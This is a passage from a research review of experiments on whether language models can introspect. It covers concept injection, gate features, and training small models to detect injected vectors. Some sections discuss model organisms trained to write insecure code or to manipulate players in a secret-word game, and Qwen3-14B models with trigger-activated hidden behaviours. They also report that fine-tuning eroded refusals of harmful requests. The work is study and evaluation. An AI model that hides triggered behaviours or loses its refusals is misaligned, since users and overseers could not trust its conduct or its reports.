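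Gurnee and colleagues also repeated part of the injected-thoughts experiment. They wrote the start of the model's reply, including the claim to have detected a thought, and let the model fill in the word. Without an injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant", which was also one of the two most common false answers from the helpful-only Opus 4 in Lindsey's study. The lens showed that "elephant" was already active while the model was reading the question. When the researchers injected the direction for another word, such as "lightning", at that stage, the model named that word on most trials.

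The researchers had already supplied the claim of detection, so this test measures only naming, and its success rate is not an improvement on Lindsey's 20%. Another experiment tested noticing. The model had to say whether a Spanish passage contained a sentence in another language, and it still found the French sentence after the researchers had swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. An odd sentence is a different kind of anomaly from an injected vector, but the result suggests that a model can notice something is out of place without using the representations it needs to name things.

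One experiment worked only on the more capable models. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active J-space directions in some of the middle layers, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 described their own "stream of consciousness" in flatter, more mechanical language. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its descriptions changed. But the larger models' descriptions of other people's experiences also became flatter, so the effect is not specific to self-knowledge.

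These experiments show that researchers with access to a frontier model can find and alter the representations behind its reports. The experiments do not identify the individual attention heads that turn those representations into words, which Zou and colleagues tried to do in small models. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

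### Tests on the newest models

Lindsey's comparison ends with Opus 4.1 because he ran it before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has released several generations of models since then. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model released in September 2026. The table of contents lists white-box analyses (studies of the model's internals) and interviews about the model's circumstances, but no concept-injection test.

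In the interviews, the model's ratings of its own sentiment were highly consistent, but training could produce consistent ratings whether or not they were accurate. The most frequent concern in the model's answers was that they might be positive only because of its training, and training could have produced that concern too. Without an intervention on the activations, the interviews cannot show whether the ratings or the stated concern depend on an internal state.

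### Access and replication

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the injections on Claude unless the company arranges it. Lindsey published his prompts, word lists, injection strengths and grading instructions, so other groups can run his protocol on models with public weights. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) ran a variant on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Results on other models would neither confirm nor refute the result for Claude. Outsiders with only text access could repeat just the first half of the prefilling experiment, and only where the developer allows prefilled replies.

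Once a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders lose even text access to it, and testing its successor means testing a different model. The same problem affects grading, because Lindsey used another closed model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the grader. By contrast, a group that downloaded Qwen3-4B can keep the same weights indefinitely.

Outside review has so far been at Anthropic's invitation. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces several experts whom the company asked to comment on the J-space study. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes how two of them questioned Lindsey over several rounds in May and June 2026, while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They did not run the experiments independently, and they had helped develop the theory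 that inspired the study.

Closed weights matter more because the doubt about look-alikes also applies to frontier models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) grants that models can detect injections accurately, but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity and then report it. Lindsey's evidence that they represent their own states is only indirect. Settling the question for Opus 4.1 would take further work on its activations, which only Anthropic can do or permit.

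There are ways to reduce the problem without publishing the weights. For its risk assessments, Anthropic already lets external evaluators test versions of its models with and without harmlessness training. A similar arrangement could let an outside group choose the concepts and controls, keep the list of injected trials secret from the graders, and have Anthropic run the injections. Outsiders can also apply the same methods to open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, already has Jacobian lens readings for some open models, so outsiders can check whether those models have a J-space of their own.

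## The case for mid-sized open models

If a model with about 30 billion parameters can detect an injected concept and name it in its own words without special training, researchers could study the ability that Lindsey found in Claude using a network that anyone can download and examine. On this view, the best choice is the smallest open model that shows the effect and already has good interpretability tools.

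*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a mid-sized open model, Google's Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. The model did better on the injected-thoughts task than other open models of similar size, and Google had already published transcoders for it. The transcoders were the main reason for the choice, because training them takes a lot of computation and few developers release any. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing these tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

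That total covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A researcher could use the same kind of tools on the 4- or 12-billion-parameter version, so the argument for the largest one depends on what it can do. The study compared Gemma3-27B only with models of similar size, so it does not show that Gemma3-27B is the smallest model with the ability.

### What Gemma3-27B can report

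The researchers used Lindsey's 50 concepts and added 450 more. Unlike Zou and colleagues, they did not first screen the concepts for success. At the best setting (layer 37, strength 4), the model detected 38% of injections and never claimed a detection on control trials. When it detected an injection, it named the right concept 47% to 66% of the time, depending on how easy the concept was to detect. These figures imply that it detected and correctly named roughly 18% to 25% of the injected concepts. Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 20% of the time in Lindsey's experiment, although the two studies used different graders and mostly different concepts.

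Detection rates for individual concepts varied widely around the average. The model detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. It did best with vivid, concrete things such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions, and it never detected "irony", "karma", "pillows" or "mirrors". Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, so the two models may detect injections in different ways despite their similar scores.

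The perfect record on control trials also depends on the wording of the prompt, which gives each trial a number. The researchers used only the numbers 1 to 10. When they wrote "Trial 30" instead, the model reliably claimed to detect a thought about apples.

### Noticing a concept and naming it

Detection was most frequent when the researchers injected concepts in the middle layers. Forced identification, in which they had already written the claim of detection, kept improving toward the last layers. This difference would be expected if detecting a concept takes more processing than naming it. Across concepts, the two rates were positively correlated only for injections in the middle-to-late layers, so the researchers treated detection and identification as mostly separate abilities and focused on detection.

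They first tested a simple explanation, that some concept vectors point in a direction that makes the model say yes. They split each vector into its component along the direction that best separated the average well-detected concept from the average poorly detected one, and a remainder. If only that direction mattered, giving a well-detected concept the component of a poorly detected one should have ruined detection. This swap lowered the detection rate from 66% to 39%, but swapping the remainder instead lowered it almost as much, to 44%.

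A second test used vectors for the difference between two concepts, such as "bread" minus "justice" and "justice" minus "bread". These vectors point in opposite directions, so a detector that responds to a single direction could respond to at most one. Both vectors triggered detection in 23% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts. Some part of the network must therefore respond to a disturbance whichever way it points.

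### Gate features and the default "no"

To find that part, the researchers took injected runs and replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its average from clean runs. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. That MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when the researchers copied its output from an injected run into a clean one.

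They then used transcoders to divide the MLP layers into features, about 262,000 per layer. Each feature received a score for its direct push on the answer:

score = activation × (decoder direction · (u_Yes − u_No))

The decoder direction is what the feature adds to the MLP's output, and u_Yes and u_No are the directions the network's final step uses to score the two words. If a feature has an activation of 5 and each unit of activation lowers "Yes" relative to "No" by 0.3, its score is −1.5. The researchers took the 200 features with the most negative scores and called them gate features. They are parts of MLP layers, unlike the gate heads Zou and colleagues found.

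The top-ranked gate is feature 9959 in layer 45. In ordinary text, it is active around emphatic negatives such as "say no" and "oh no". In the experiment, its activation is highest when there is no injection and falls as the injection grows stronger in either direction. By default it pushes the model toward "No", and an injection weakens this push. This fits Lindsey's remark that models never encounter concept injection during training, so any mechanism for detecting it must have developed for another purpose.

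To test the gates, the researchers returned them to their values from clean runs during injected runs, which turned them back up. They call this ablation, although the word usually means switching a component off. For a gate with an activation of 9 in the clean run and 2 in the injected run, they would add 7 units of its decoder direction to the MLP's output. Doing this for the top-ranked gates cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the opposite experiment, they gave the gates in a clean run their values from an injected run, and the model falsely reported an injection on up to 25.1% of trials.

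Restoring the gates removed about three-quarters of the detections, and suppressing them in clean runs reproduced about two-thirds of the original detection rate. This is partly because the researchers had picked the features that push hardest toward "No". But the 200 features that push hardest toward "Yes" had almost no effect in the same two experiments, so a strong direct push on the answer is not enough to explain the result.

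### Evidence carriers

An upside-down V needs at least two steps. A single feature adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, so as a vector is scaled from negative to positive its activation can only rise or only fall. Suppose that s is the injection strength, one earlier feature responds to positive values and another to negative ones, and both suppress a gate:

c₁ = max(0, s), c₂ = max(0, −s), gate = max(0, 10 − c₁ − c₂)

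The gate is at 10 with no injection and at 6 when the injection strength is 4 or −4. The researchers looked for earlier features that behave like c₁ and c₂, meaning features that become more active as an injection gets stronger and whose connections to the gates suppress them. They call these features evidence carriers and found hundreds of thousands of them, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a geology feature for "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal changes of topic.

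For six concepts, the researchers restored all the carriers of the top gate to their clean values during an injection, which roughly doubled the gate's activation, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Restoring just the top 5% of carriers also raised it substantially, but restoring features with weak connections to the gate barely changed it. This is good evidence that the carriers suppress the gate.

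Suppression of the gate is a weaker explanation of why the model misses some concepts. The carriers suppressed the gate both for "trees", which the model detected 97% of the time, and for "monuments", which it never detected. They suppressed the gate somewhat less for poorly detected concepts, but the correlation between the gate's activation and detection was only −0.23.

The same interventions gave very different results for the two groups of features:

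| | Gate features | Evidence carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features in the test | up to 200 | 441,000 |
| Detection with an injection, before the change | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| Detection with an injection, features restored to clean values | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Detection in clean runs, features set to injected values | up to 25.1% | about 10.5% |
| Forced identification with an injection, before and after restoring | 57.7% → 46.2% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

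In the fourth row, setting the carriers to their injected values in a clean run produced fewer than half as many false reports as changing the gates directly. If the carriers were the main way an injection suppresses the gates, the two counts should have been about equal. Something else must help suppress the gates. It may be attention, MLP features outside the selected group, or activity at earlier tokens, since the researchers intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

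No small set of carriers was necessary or sufficient for detection. The 24 layers of transcoders after the injection have about 6.3 million features, and 441,000 of them, or 7%, are carriers. A list that long describes a general tendency in the network more than a circuit whose parts a person could check.

### Steering attribution

The researchers also developed a calculation, steering attribution, that estimates how much of an injection's effect passes through each feature. A feature can respond strongly to an injection and have no influence on the answer, or influence the answer without responding to the injection. The calculation therefore multiplies the two quantities:

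∂L/∂s = Σ (∂L/∂A_f)(∂A_f/∂s) + error term

L is the quantity of interest, such as the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No", s is the injection strength, and A_f is the activation of feature f. If a feature rises by 3 for each unit of strength, and each unit of the feature raises the gap by 0.2, the feature adds 0.6 to the gap per unit of strength. A feature that rises by 10 but does not affect the gap contributes nothing. The error term covers what the features fail to reconstruct. Because the effects change with strength, the researchers added up the contributions in small steps from zero to full strength.

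Layer 45 was again the most important MLP layer, with an earlier contribution from layer 38. For "bread", the calculation traced a path from food-related and more general features, through evidence carriers in the middle layers, to feature 9959. The study presents this as independent confirmation of the gate's role. The calculation differs from the ablations but uses the same transcoders, so a poorly defined feature could distort both results.

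Attention looks more important here than in the ablations, where replacing the output of any one attention layer had little effect on detection. Attention in layers 39 and 61 contributed strongly for several concepts. None of the 50 heads with the highest attribution scores individually helped to distinguish detected concepts from missed ones. The researchers conclude that attention layers contribute collectively and that their role remains unclear. Zou and colleagues changed 32 heads at once, chosen from a range of four to eight layers. Tests of single heads and single layers could have missed a similar group in Gemma3-27B.

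### How far to trust the transcoders

Zou and colleagues object that a transcoder's features may not match the model's own computation, and that the study depends on a language model as grader and on cut-offs for attribution scores. The first objection applies less to the interventions, because the original MLP layers kept running and the researchers only added a correction to their output. The drop from 39.5% to 10.1% is therefore a real effect in Gemma3-27B. The objection applies more to how that effect is divided into features and what the features mean, since both depend on the transcoder. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the feature labels from the texts that activated each feature most.

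The number of evidence carriers is especially doubtful. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), the technical paper on the tools, lists several open problems with sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders but break an activation into features instead of approximating a layer's computation. One is feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small set becomes several narrower ones in a larger set. If transcoders split features in the same way, a set with 16,000 features per layer might have yielded far fewer carriers from the same network. The paper also notes that sparse autoencoders introduce errors and miss some features, and that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of their quality.

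Checks on small models may not carry over to mid-sized ones. The published scores for how well a short description predicts a feature's activity come from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced the previous generation of tools, found that transcoders disrupted a 2-billion-parameter model's predictions more than comparable sparse autoencoders did. One of several possible reasons it gave was that transcoders scale less well to larger models and newer designs. The newer transcoders have an optional shortcut that handles the linear part of an MLP layer's work and improves their accuracy, so the older result is a reason for caution but may not apply to them.

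Cross-layer transcoders, the best tool for tracing a path across layers, do not exist for Gemma3-27B. Google DeepMind trained them only for the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter models. A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate set of output weights for every pair of an earlier and a later layer, plus one set within each layer, for a total of 171 sets in a model with 18 layers and 1,953 in one with 62. With single-layer transcoders, a feature spread over several layers can look like several unrelated features.

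Even the comparison between training stages depends on how well the transcoders fit each model. The study found the top gate's upside-down V much weaker in the base model, which suggests that post-training develops the mechanism. But the study analyzed both models with transcoders trained for the post-trained version, which may describe the base model less accurately.

### What the compromise costs

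Running Gemma3-27B takes about seven times as much computation per token as running a 4-billion-parameter model. Even if it had twice as many attention heads as Qwen3-4B, the exhaustive sweep that Zou and colleagues ran would take about 14 times as much computation, which is still within reach of a university group. Scoring makes a bigger difference, because Zou and colleagues read each answer from the first output token, while the Gemma study needed a written reply and a grader to judge it. The Gemma study's main measurement took 50,000 replies, and each point on its ablation curves used 1,000.

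The transcoders also require a lot of memory. Gemma3-27B has a residual stream of 5,376 numbers, so a transcoder with 262,000 features needs about 2.8 billion parameters for a single layer. Covering the 24 layers after the injection takes about 68 billion, two and a half times as many as the model itself. At two bytes per parameter, the model and these transcoders take up about 190 gigabytes, which would fit on the eight A40 processors that Zou and colleagues used. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team that built the tools, warns that circuit analysis can become very computationally demanding in larger models and suggests using 16,000 features per layer instead. That would reduce the 68 billion parameters to about 4 billion but make the analysis less detailed.

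A university group can afford to use these tools but not to build them. What outsiders can study in mid-sized open models therefore depends on what a company decides to release, as it does with frontier models. The dependence is weaker because anyone who has downloaded the published weights and transcoders can keep using them. But according to the same post, the team has given basic research on such tools a lower priority, so future open models may not come with an equivalent set.

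Mid-sized open models keep the most useful strengths of both small open models and frontier models. Gemma3-27B names unscreened concepts in its own words about as often as Opus 4.1 did, and anyone can repeat the interventions because the researchers have published their code and the full list of concepts. But with a model this size, researchers lose the prospect of a nearly complete account. The gates are a well-supported part of the mechanism, while the evidence carriers are closer to a statistical description of what comes before the gates.

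Some of that loss comes from the choice of method, and researchers could use the 12-billion-parameter Gemma to measure how much. Zou and colleagues have already found gate heads in it, and Google DeepMind has published transcoders for every layer. Researchers could run one detection task on that model, trace it through both attention heads and transcoder features, and check whether changing the heads also changes the features that maintain the default "no".

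## The case for training the capacity into a small model

Researchers can train the ability into a network small enough to examine in detail, then study it there. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. The same network before training serves as an unusually good control. Lindsey suggests this approach as a next step, and thinks that light training might also remove differences between models that come from post-training quirks rather than capability.

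A model organism is useful only if it resembles the models it stands in for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that an organism must show the target behaviour reliably and stay about as capable as the original model. The paper also compares six earlier projects. All six reported how often the behaviour appeared, but only one fully reported how natural its organisms' activations remained.

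The training in these experiments is cheap because it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W and an input x, the adapted layer computes

h = (W + c·BA)x

where c is a constant and B and A are thin matrices whose narrow side has length r, the rank. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. A rank-32 adapter for it has 256,000 and a rank-1 adapter has 8,000. Switching the adapter off restores the original model.

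### Teaching models to detect injections

Rivera trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report brief injections. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) tried the same approach on seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They injected each concept only at the prompt's last token, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Unlike Lindsey's injections, these stopped before the reply, so they were less likely to push a word directly into the output.

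The training set contained 6,828 examples about injections, built mainly from 500 concepts at six strengths. It also contained an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples to protect the model's other abilities. In half of the injection examples, the right answer was the name of the injected concept. The rest included prompts with no injection, with a random vector, or with a misleading hint about the concept. Training took about four hours per model on one A100 processor. Rivera and Africa tested the models on 121 concepts that had not appeared in training.

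| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct concept named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |

The paper's headline figures, 95.5% and 71.2%, come from a mid-sized model. But Gemma 2 9B named more concepts correctly than any of the larger models, and Qwen 2.5 7B detected almost as many injections as Llama 3 70B. So size doesn't explain why the two weakest models did poorly.

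Some of these figures vary between tests. Llama 3 8B detected 43.3% of injections in the main experiment but 88% at the same depth in a separate test that compared depths. None of the trained models claimed a detection on clean prompts in the main experiment, but Gemma 2 9B did so 5% of the time in another test at the same layer and token.

### What the trained detector responds to

Rivera and Africa had a theoretical reason to expect success. They suppose that activations at the chosen layer vary randomly around an average, with covariance Σ. How easy it is to detect a vector v at strength α then depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

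SNR = α·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The ratio is the size of the injection divided by the standard deviation of activations in the same direction. If a vector has length 1 and α is 4, the ratio is 2 where the standard deviation is 2, and 8 where it is 0.5. Under these assumptions, the best detector takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. The theory predicts that detection rises sharply as the injection gets stronger. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate rose from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

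Detection also depended on the vector's direction. Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors in several other ways, rescaled them to equal length, and compared them with the training vectors by cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The model detected 64% to 96% of the vectors from methods with an average similarity of about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% from methods below 0.3. They conclude that it had learned to detect particular directions, not anomalies in general. However, the training examples had taught it to answer "no" to random vectors, which partly explains why it failed to detect some anomalies.

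### A one-billion-parameter model

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) worked with much smaller models in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They injected a vector into one of ten sentences and trained each model to give the number of that sentence, a form of the localization task. Llama-1B, the smallest, was trained on only about 1,000 examples in each of three passes. Its accuracy on concepts outside the training set rose from 9.6%, roughly chance, to 60.6%. These figures are averages over a grid of layers and injection strengths, so they describe typical settings rather than the best one.

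The evidence that the training taught something more general is much weaker. Hahami and colleagues gave the trained models a second task, which was to identify which of two sentences contained the stronger injection. Llama-1B's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing gives 50%. The 52.2% also comes from a different version of the model, which had also learned to name the concept. The version that reached 60.6% on localization scored 47.8% on strength.

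The untrained model's score of 30.2% is odd. Each trial ran twice with the injection strengths swapped, so a model that always picked the first sentence would score exactly 50%. A score of 30.2% means the untrained model tended to pick the sentence with the weaker injection, so injection strength was already affecting its answers before training. If the scoring worked as described, reversing those answers would have given 69.8% accuracy, higher than the trained model's.

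Hahami and colleagues also report that every model reached 100% on both tasks after training with concept vectors. These are the highest scores anywhere in the grid, and the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models had already reached 100% on both tasks before training. Llama-1B's maximum on the strength task rose from 49.9% to 100%, so the training helped at some combination of layer and strengths, but the average was 52.2%, so this peak is not typical of the grid.

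Training improved the larger models less. Average localization accuracy rose from 14.4% to 34.7% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 16.8% to 28.3% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The choice of layers may explain part of this. The training injections went into layers 0 to 15, which is all of Llama-1B but only about half of the larger models, while the tests covered every third layer of each model. If training used the same layers for all three models, many of the tests on the larger two were at layers that training had not covered.

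### Reports of trained-in behaviour

A model can also learn a behaviour from examples and then describe it without any training on descriptions. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to prefer risky bets, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model gets someone to say a secret word without saying it first. When asked afterwards, the models could often say what they had learned to do.

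*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest change that produces such reports. It used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for risky bets and models with 27 and 32 billion parameters for the other two settings, so only one of the models was small. The table shows how often the models correctly described the trained behaviour. The last two columns are for two secret words in the game.

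| Change to the model | Risky bets | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapters in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| One rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Steering vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The single-layer figures come from the best layer in each setting, which slightly inflates them. Even so, an adapter in one layer does nearly as well as adapters throughout the network, and a single steering vector recovers almost all of that adapter's effect.

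With rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the adapter can push the layer's output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. If that amount is about the same for every input, the adapter is effectively a steering vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA fine-tuning essentially added a steering vector in many cases where models had generalized surprisingly far beyond their training data.

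This makes a self-report easier to explain fully, but also less impressive. A vector that stands for risk would push the model toward risky bets, and toward the word "risk" when someone asks "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The vector would cause both the bets and the answer without the model needing to register anything about itself. Lindsey's example of a model stimulated to say "love" has the same weakness. A useful control would be to ask the steered model about another person's taste for risk. If it answered "risk" again, the vector would be changing what the model says about everyone.

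Bozoukov and colleagues also found no sign of a general ability for self-description. The vectors for risky bets and insecure code had similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Betting vectors produced correct reports about insecure code in only 18% to 22% of answers, and code vectors produced correct reports about betting in 10% to 11%.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a related result in Qwen3-8B. After being trained to begin its replies with assigned words, the model could answer when asked what its first word would be, although that question was not in its training. But it may have given the assigned word simply because it was starting a reply. The paper's test for the second word is less open to this explanation.

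Self-reports are less reliable when the behaviour appears only after a narrow trigger, such as a rare string in the prompt. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) addresses this by training a second adapter on top of Qwen3-14B models with such hidden behaviours. While the model completes general statements about itself, the training pulls its activations toward the direction that distinguishes its fine-tuning data from neutral text. The adapter revealed all seven hidden behaviours, while training with a random direction instead produced no reports. An older method, which trains one adapter on many model organisms and applies it to new ones, missed some behaviours completely, and in those cases more than 95% of its reports described behaviours the model did not have.

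### Whether training installs a different mechanism

The main objection to training the capacity into a small model is that training rewards a correct answer however the model arrives at it. Claude Opus 4.1 had no known training on concept injection, but a small model trained on thousands of labelled injections may build a detector for exactly those injections. A researcher who analysed the internals of Ferrara's fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B might learn how a fine-tuned model solves the task but nothing about Claude.

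Rivera and Africa's theory strengthens the objection. If a weighted sum of activations is enough to detect an injection, a model can learn the task without representing anything about itself. The fast learning in these experiments fits that explanation, but it would also fit a model that already had the ability and only needed to learn when to use it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model not trained on the task detected 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false positives, once the prompt included a document explaining how detection might work.

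Tests on held-out concepts address only part of this objection. They show that the model did not memorize 500 vectors. But the vectors for those concepts came from the same method at the same layer, and detection nearly disappeared when other methods produced vectors with very different directions.

A better test is whether the training improves tasks the model never practised. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman ran several such tests in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They used Gemma3-27B, which they call small but this report classes as mid-sized. They trained one adapter only to detect injections and another to name the injected concept as well. They injected at strength 1, only while the model was reading the prompt, and some prompts asked for arbitrary code words such as "east" and "west" instead of "yes" and "no".

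Both adapters detected every injection of 50 new concepts and gave no false alarms. The second adapter named the concept correctly on 84.6% of injection trials, and the detection-only adapter did so on 2.6%, compared with 0% before training. Neither adapter significantly improved the model's ability to think about a concept on instruction, measured as in Lindsey's fourth experiment. In a small test with six concepts, including concrete and spears, both the detection-only model and the untrained model classified all six as living things.

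Thompson and colleagues conclude that these skills may have little to do with a model of oneself. The results count against a single general faculty, but they do not show that trained detectors differ from those that arise without special training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detecting a concept and naming it were mostly separate abilities in Gemma3-27B, which had no such training, so it is unsurprising that a trained detector cannot name concepts. The lack of transfer to deliberate control is also unsurprising if, as Lindsey suspects of Claude, such abilities come from several narrow circuits.

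Comparing mechanisms before and after training would be more informative. Rivera and Africa began this work in Gemma 2 9B by tracking how an injection changes the residual stream. The change gradually turns toward a direction shared by all concepts, and its average similarity to that direction rises from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the final layer. A formula of the form Av + b, which rotates, stretches and shifts the injected vector v, predicted the final change with a similarity of 0.85. Adding the predicted change directly at the final layer produced almost the same probability of a detection report as a normal injection (0.503 and 0.502), while adding the original vector there produced a lower probability (0.326).

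The same kind of formula worked almost as well in the untrained model, with a similarity of 0.79, but its predictions did not trigger detection in the trained model. Rivera and Africa infer that fine-tuning redirected an existing computation instead of building a new one. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence of introspection. Every layer adds to the residual stream and carries earlier changes forward, so an injection could have a fairly predictable effect at the end of any transformer, even one that detects no injections, as was the case with untrained Gemma 2 9B.

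The trained mechanism looks different from those in earlier studies, but the experiments are hard to compare. Removing the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed detection by less than 3%, whereas Zou and colleagues obtained large effects by changing 32 heads across several layers at once. The trained model also has a shared direction, while *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found several independent directions in untrained Gemma3-27B, each of which could trigger detection when pushed either way. However, Rivera and Africa found their shared direction at the end of the network, where it mostly raises the score for "Yes" and lowers the score for "No". Any detector that answers in words would need something similar there.

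Gemma3-27B would allow a cleaner comparison because it has both known gate features and trained adapters. Thompson and colleagues inject at layer 42, just before the most important gate, at layer 45. If restoring that gate to its clean value also prevented the trained model from reporting injections, training would have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. If restoring the gate made no difference, training would probably have created a separate mechanism.

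### Side effects

Detection training can damage the model researchers wanted to study. Gemma 2 9B, the best of Rivera and Africa's small models, lost most of its ability to solve school mathematics problems. Scaling the adapter down recovers some of the loss. The table shows the effect on detection, general knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (GSM8K).

| Adapter strength | Detection | MMLU | GSM8K |
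|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| 1 | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

At full strength, this model doesn't meet the requirement that a model organism stay about as capable as the original. A strength of 0.7 looks like a better compromise for research than 0.9, since its 77% detection rate leaves plenty of successes to analyze. Hahami and colleagues report much smaller losses in capability. In their version with the best localization, Llama-1B's MMLU score fell from 49.1% to 46.7%.

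Training also weakened refusals. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1 of 100 harmful requests before training and 23 afterwards, without any steering. Rivera and Africa attribute this to fine-tuning in general. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning can erode safety training even when the data are harmless. An adapter trained only on the ordinary instruction-following examples would show how much of the damage comes from learning to detect injections.

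Detection also did not help the models resist steering. When Rivera and Africa steered five models toward wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Part of the gap arises because strong steering made the original models incoherent, and incoherent replies did not count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent, while the trained models remained fluent.

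## Whether a small model's correct report shows introspection

Even without special training, a small model sometimes correctly reports that a researcher has injected a concept. A bias toward answering "yes" could produce the same report, so the model may not have detected the injection.

### Yes-bias in Llama-3.1-8B

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, looked for this bias in Llama-3.1-8B. They injected a concept vector into a sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. Instead of grading a written reply, they compared the model's raw scores (logits) for "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer. They then calculated how far the injection had moved the gap between the two scores:

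Δ = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] with injection − [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] without injection

Without an injection, the gap was −3.96, a strong preference for "no". The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19, to an average of −0.77. After adjustment for the model's initial preference, this looked like 97.3% detection accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The adjustment is generous, because the model still leaned toward "no" after the injection. The probability of "yes" against "no" was about 32%, up from about 2%.

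The researchers then ran Lindsey's control for yes-bias, repeating the injections with factual questions whose answer is plainly no. At the setting that had produced 97.3% accuracy, the gap on these questions rose by 3.22, slightly more than on the detection question. The table shows the average shifts over five injection strengths.

| Injection layer | Detection question | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
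| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the detection shift and the factual shift had a correlation of 0.999. They were also almost the same size. The net signal (detection shift minus factual shift) averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.033. "Yes-bias" is a slightly misleading name for this effect, because injections from layer 8 onward pushed the model toward "no" on both kinds of question.

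Hahami and colleagues repeat these figures in their later paper on fine-tuning, but in an appendix they attribute the same two numbers to a different set of layers and strengths and conclude that the model's detections are genuine. The control question there was whether 1 + 1 = 3. If answers about arithmetic rise and fall with answers about injections, it is hard to see how that supports genuine detection. The main text is more credible than the appendix because it agrees with the full table in the earlier paper.

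### What localization tasks rule out

A bias toward answering yes doesn't help a model in a localization task. Victor Godet asked models which of five numbered sentences contained an injected thought, and Hahami and colleagues used a version with ten sentences. They kept the text the same and moved the injection through all ten positions, so a model that always chose the same number would be right 10% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, which had shown no real detection on the yes-or-no question, was right up to 88% of the time. It also picked the stronger of two injections with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities depended on injecting in early layers. Localization fell to chance for injections beyond layer 8, and accuracy on strength comparisons averaged 47% at layers 15 to 30.

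These answers depend on the model's activations, because nothing in the text changed. But a vector added in the first few layers changes how the rest of the network processes a sentence, much as different wording would, so the model may simply choose the sentence that stands out.

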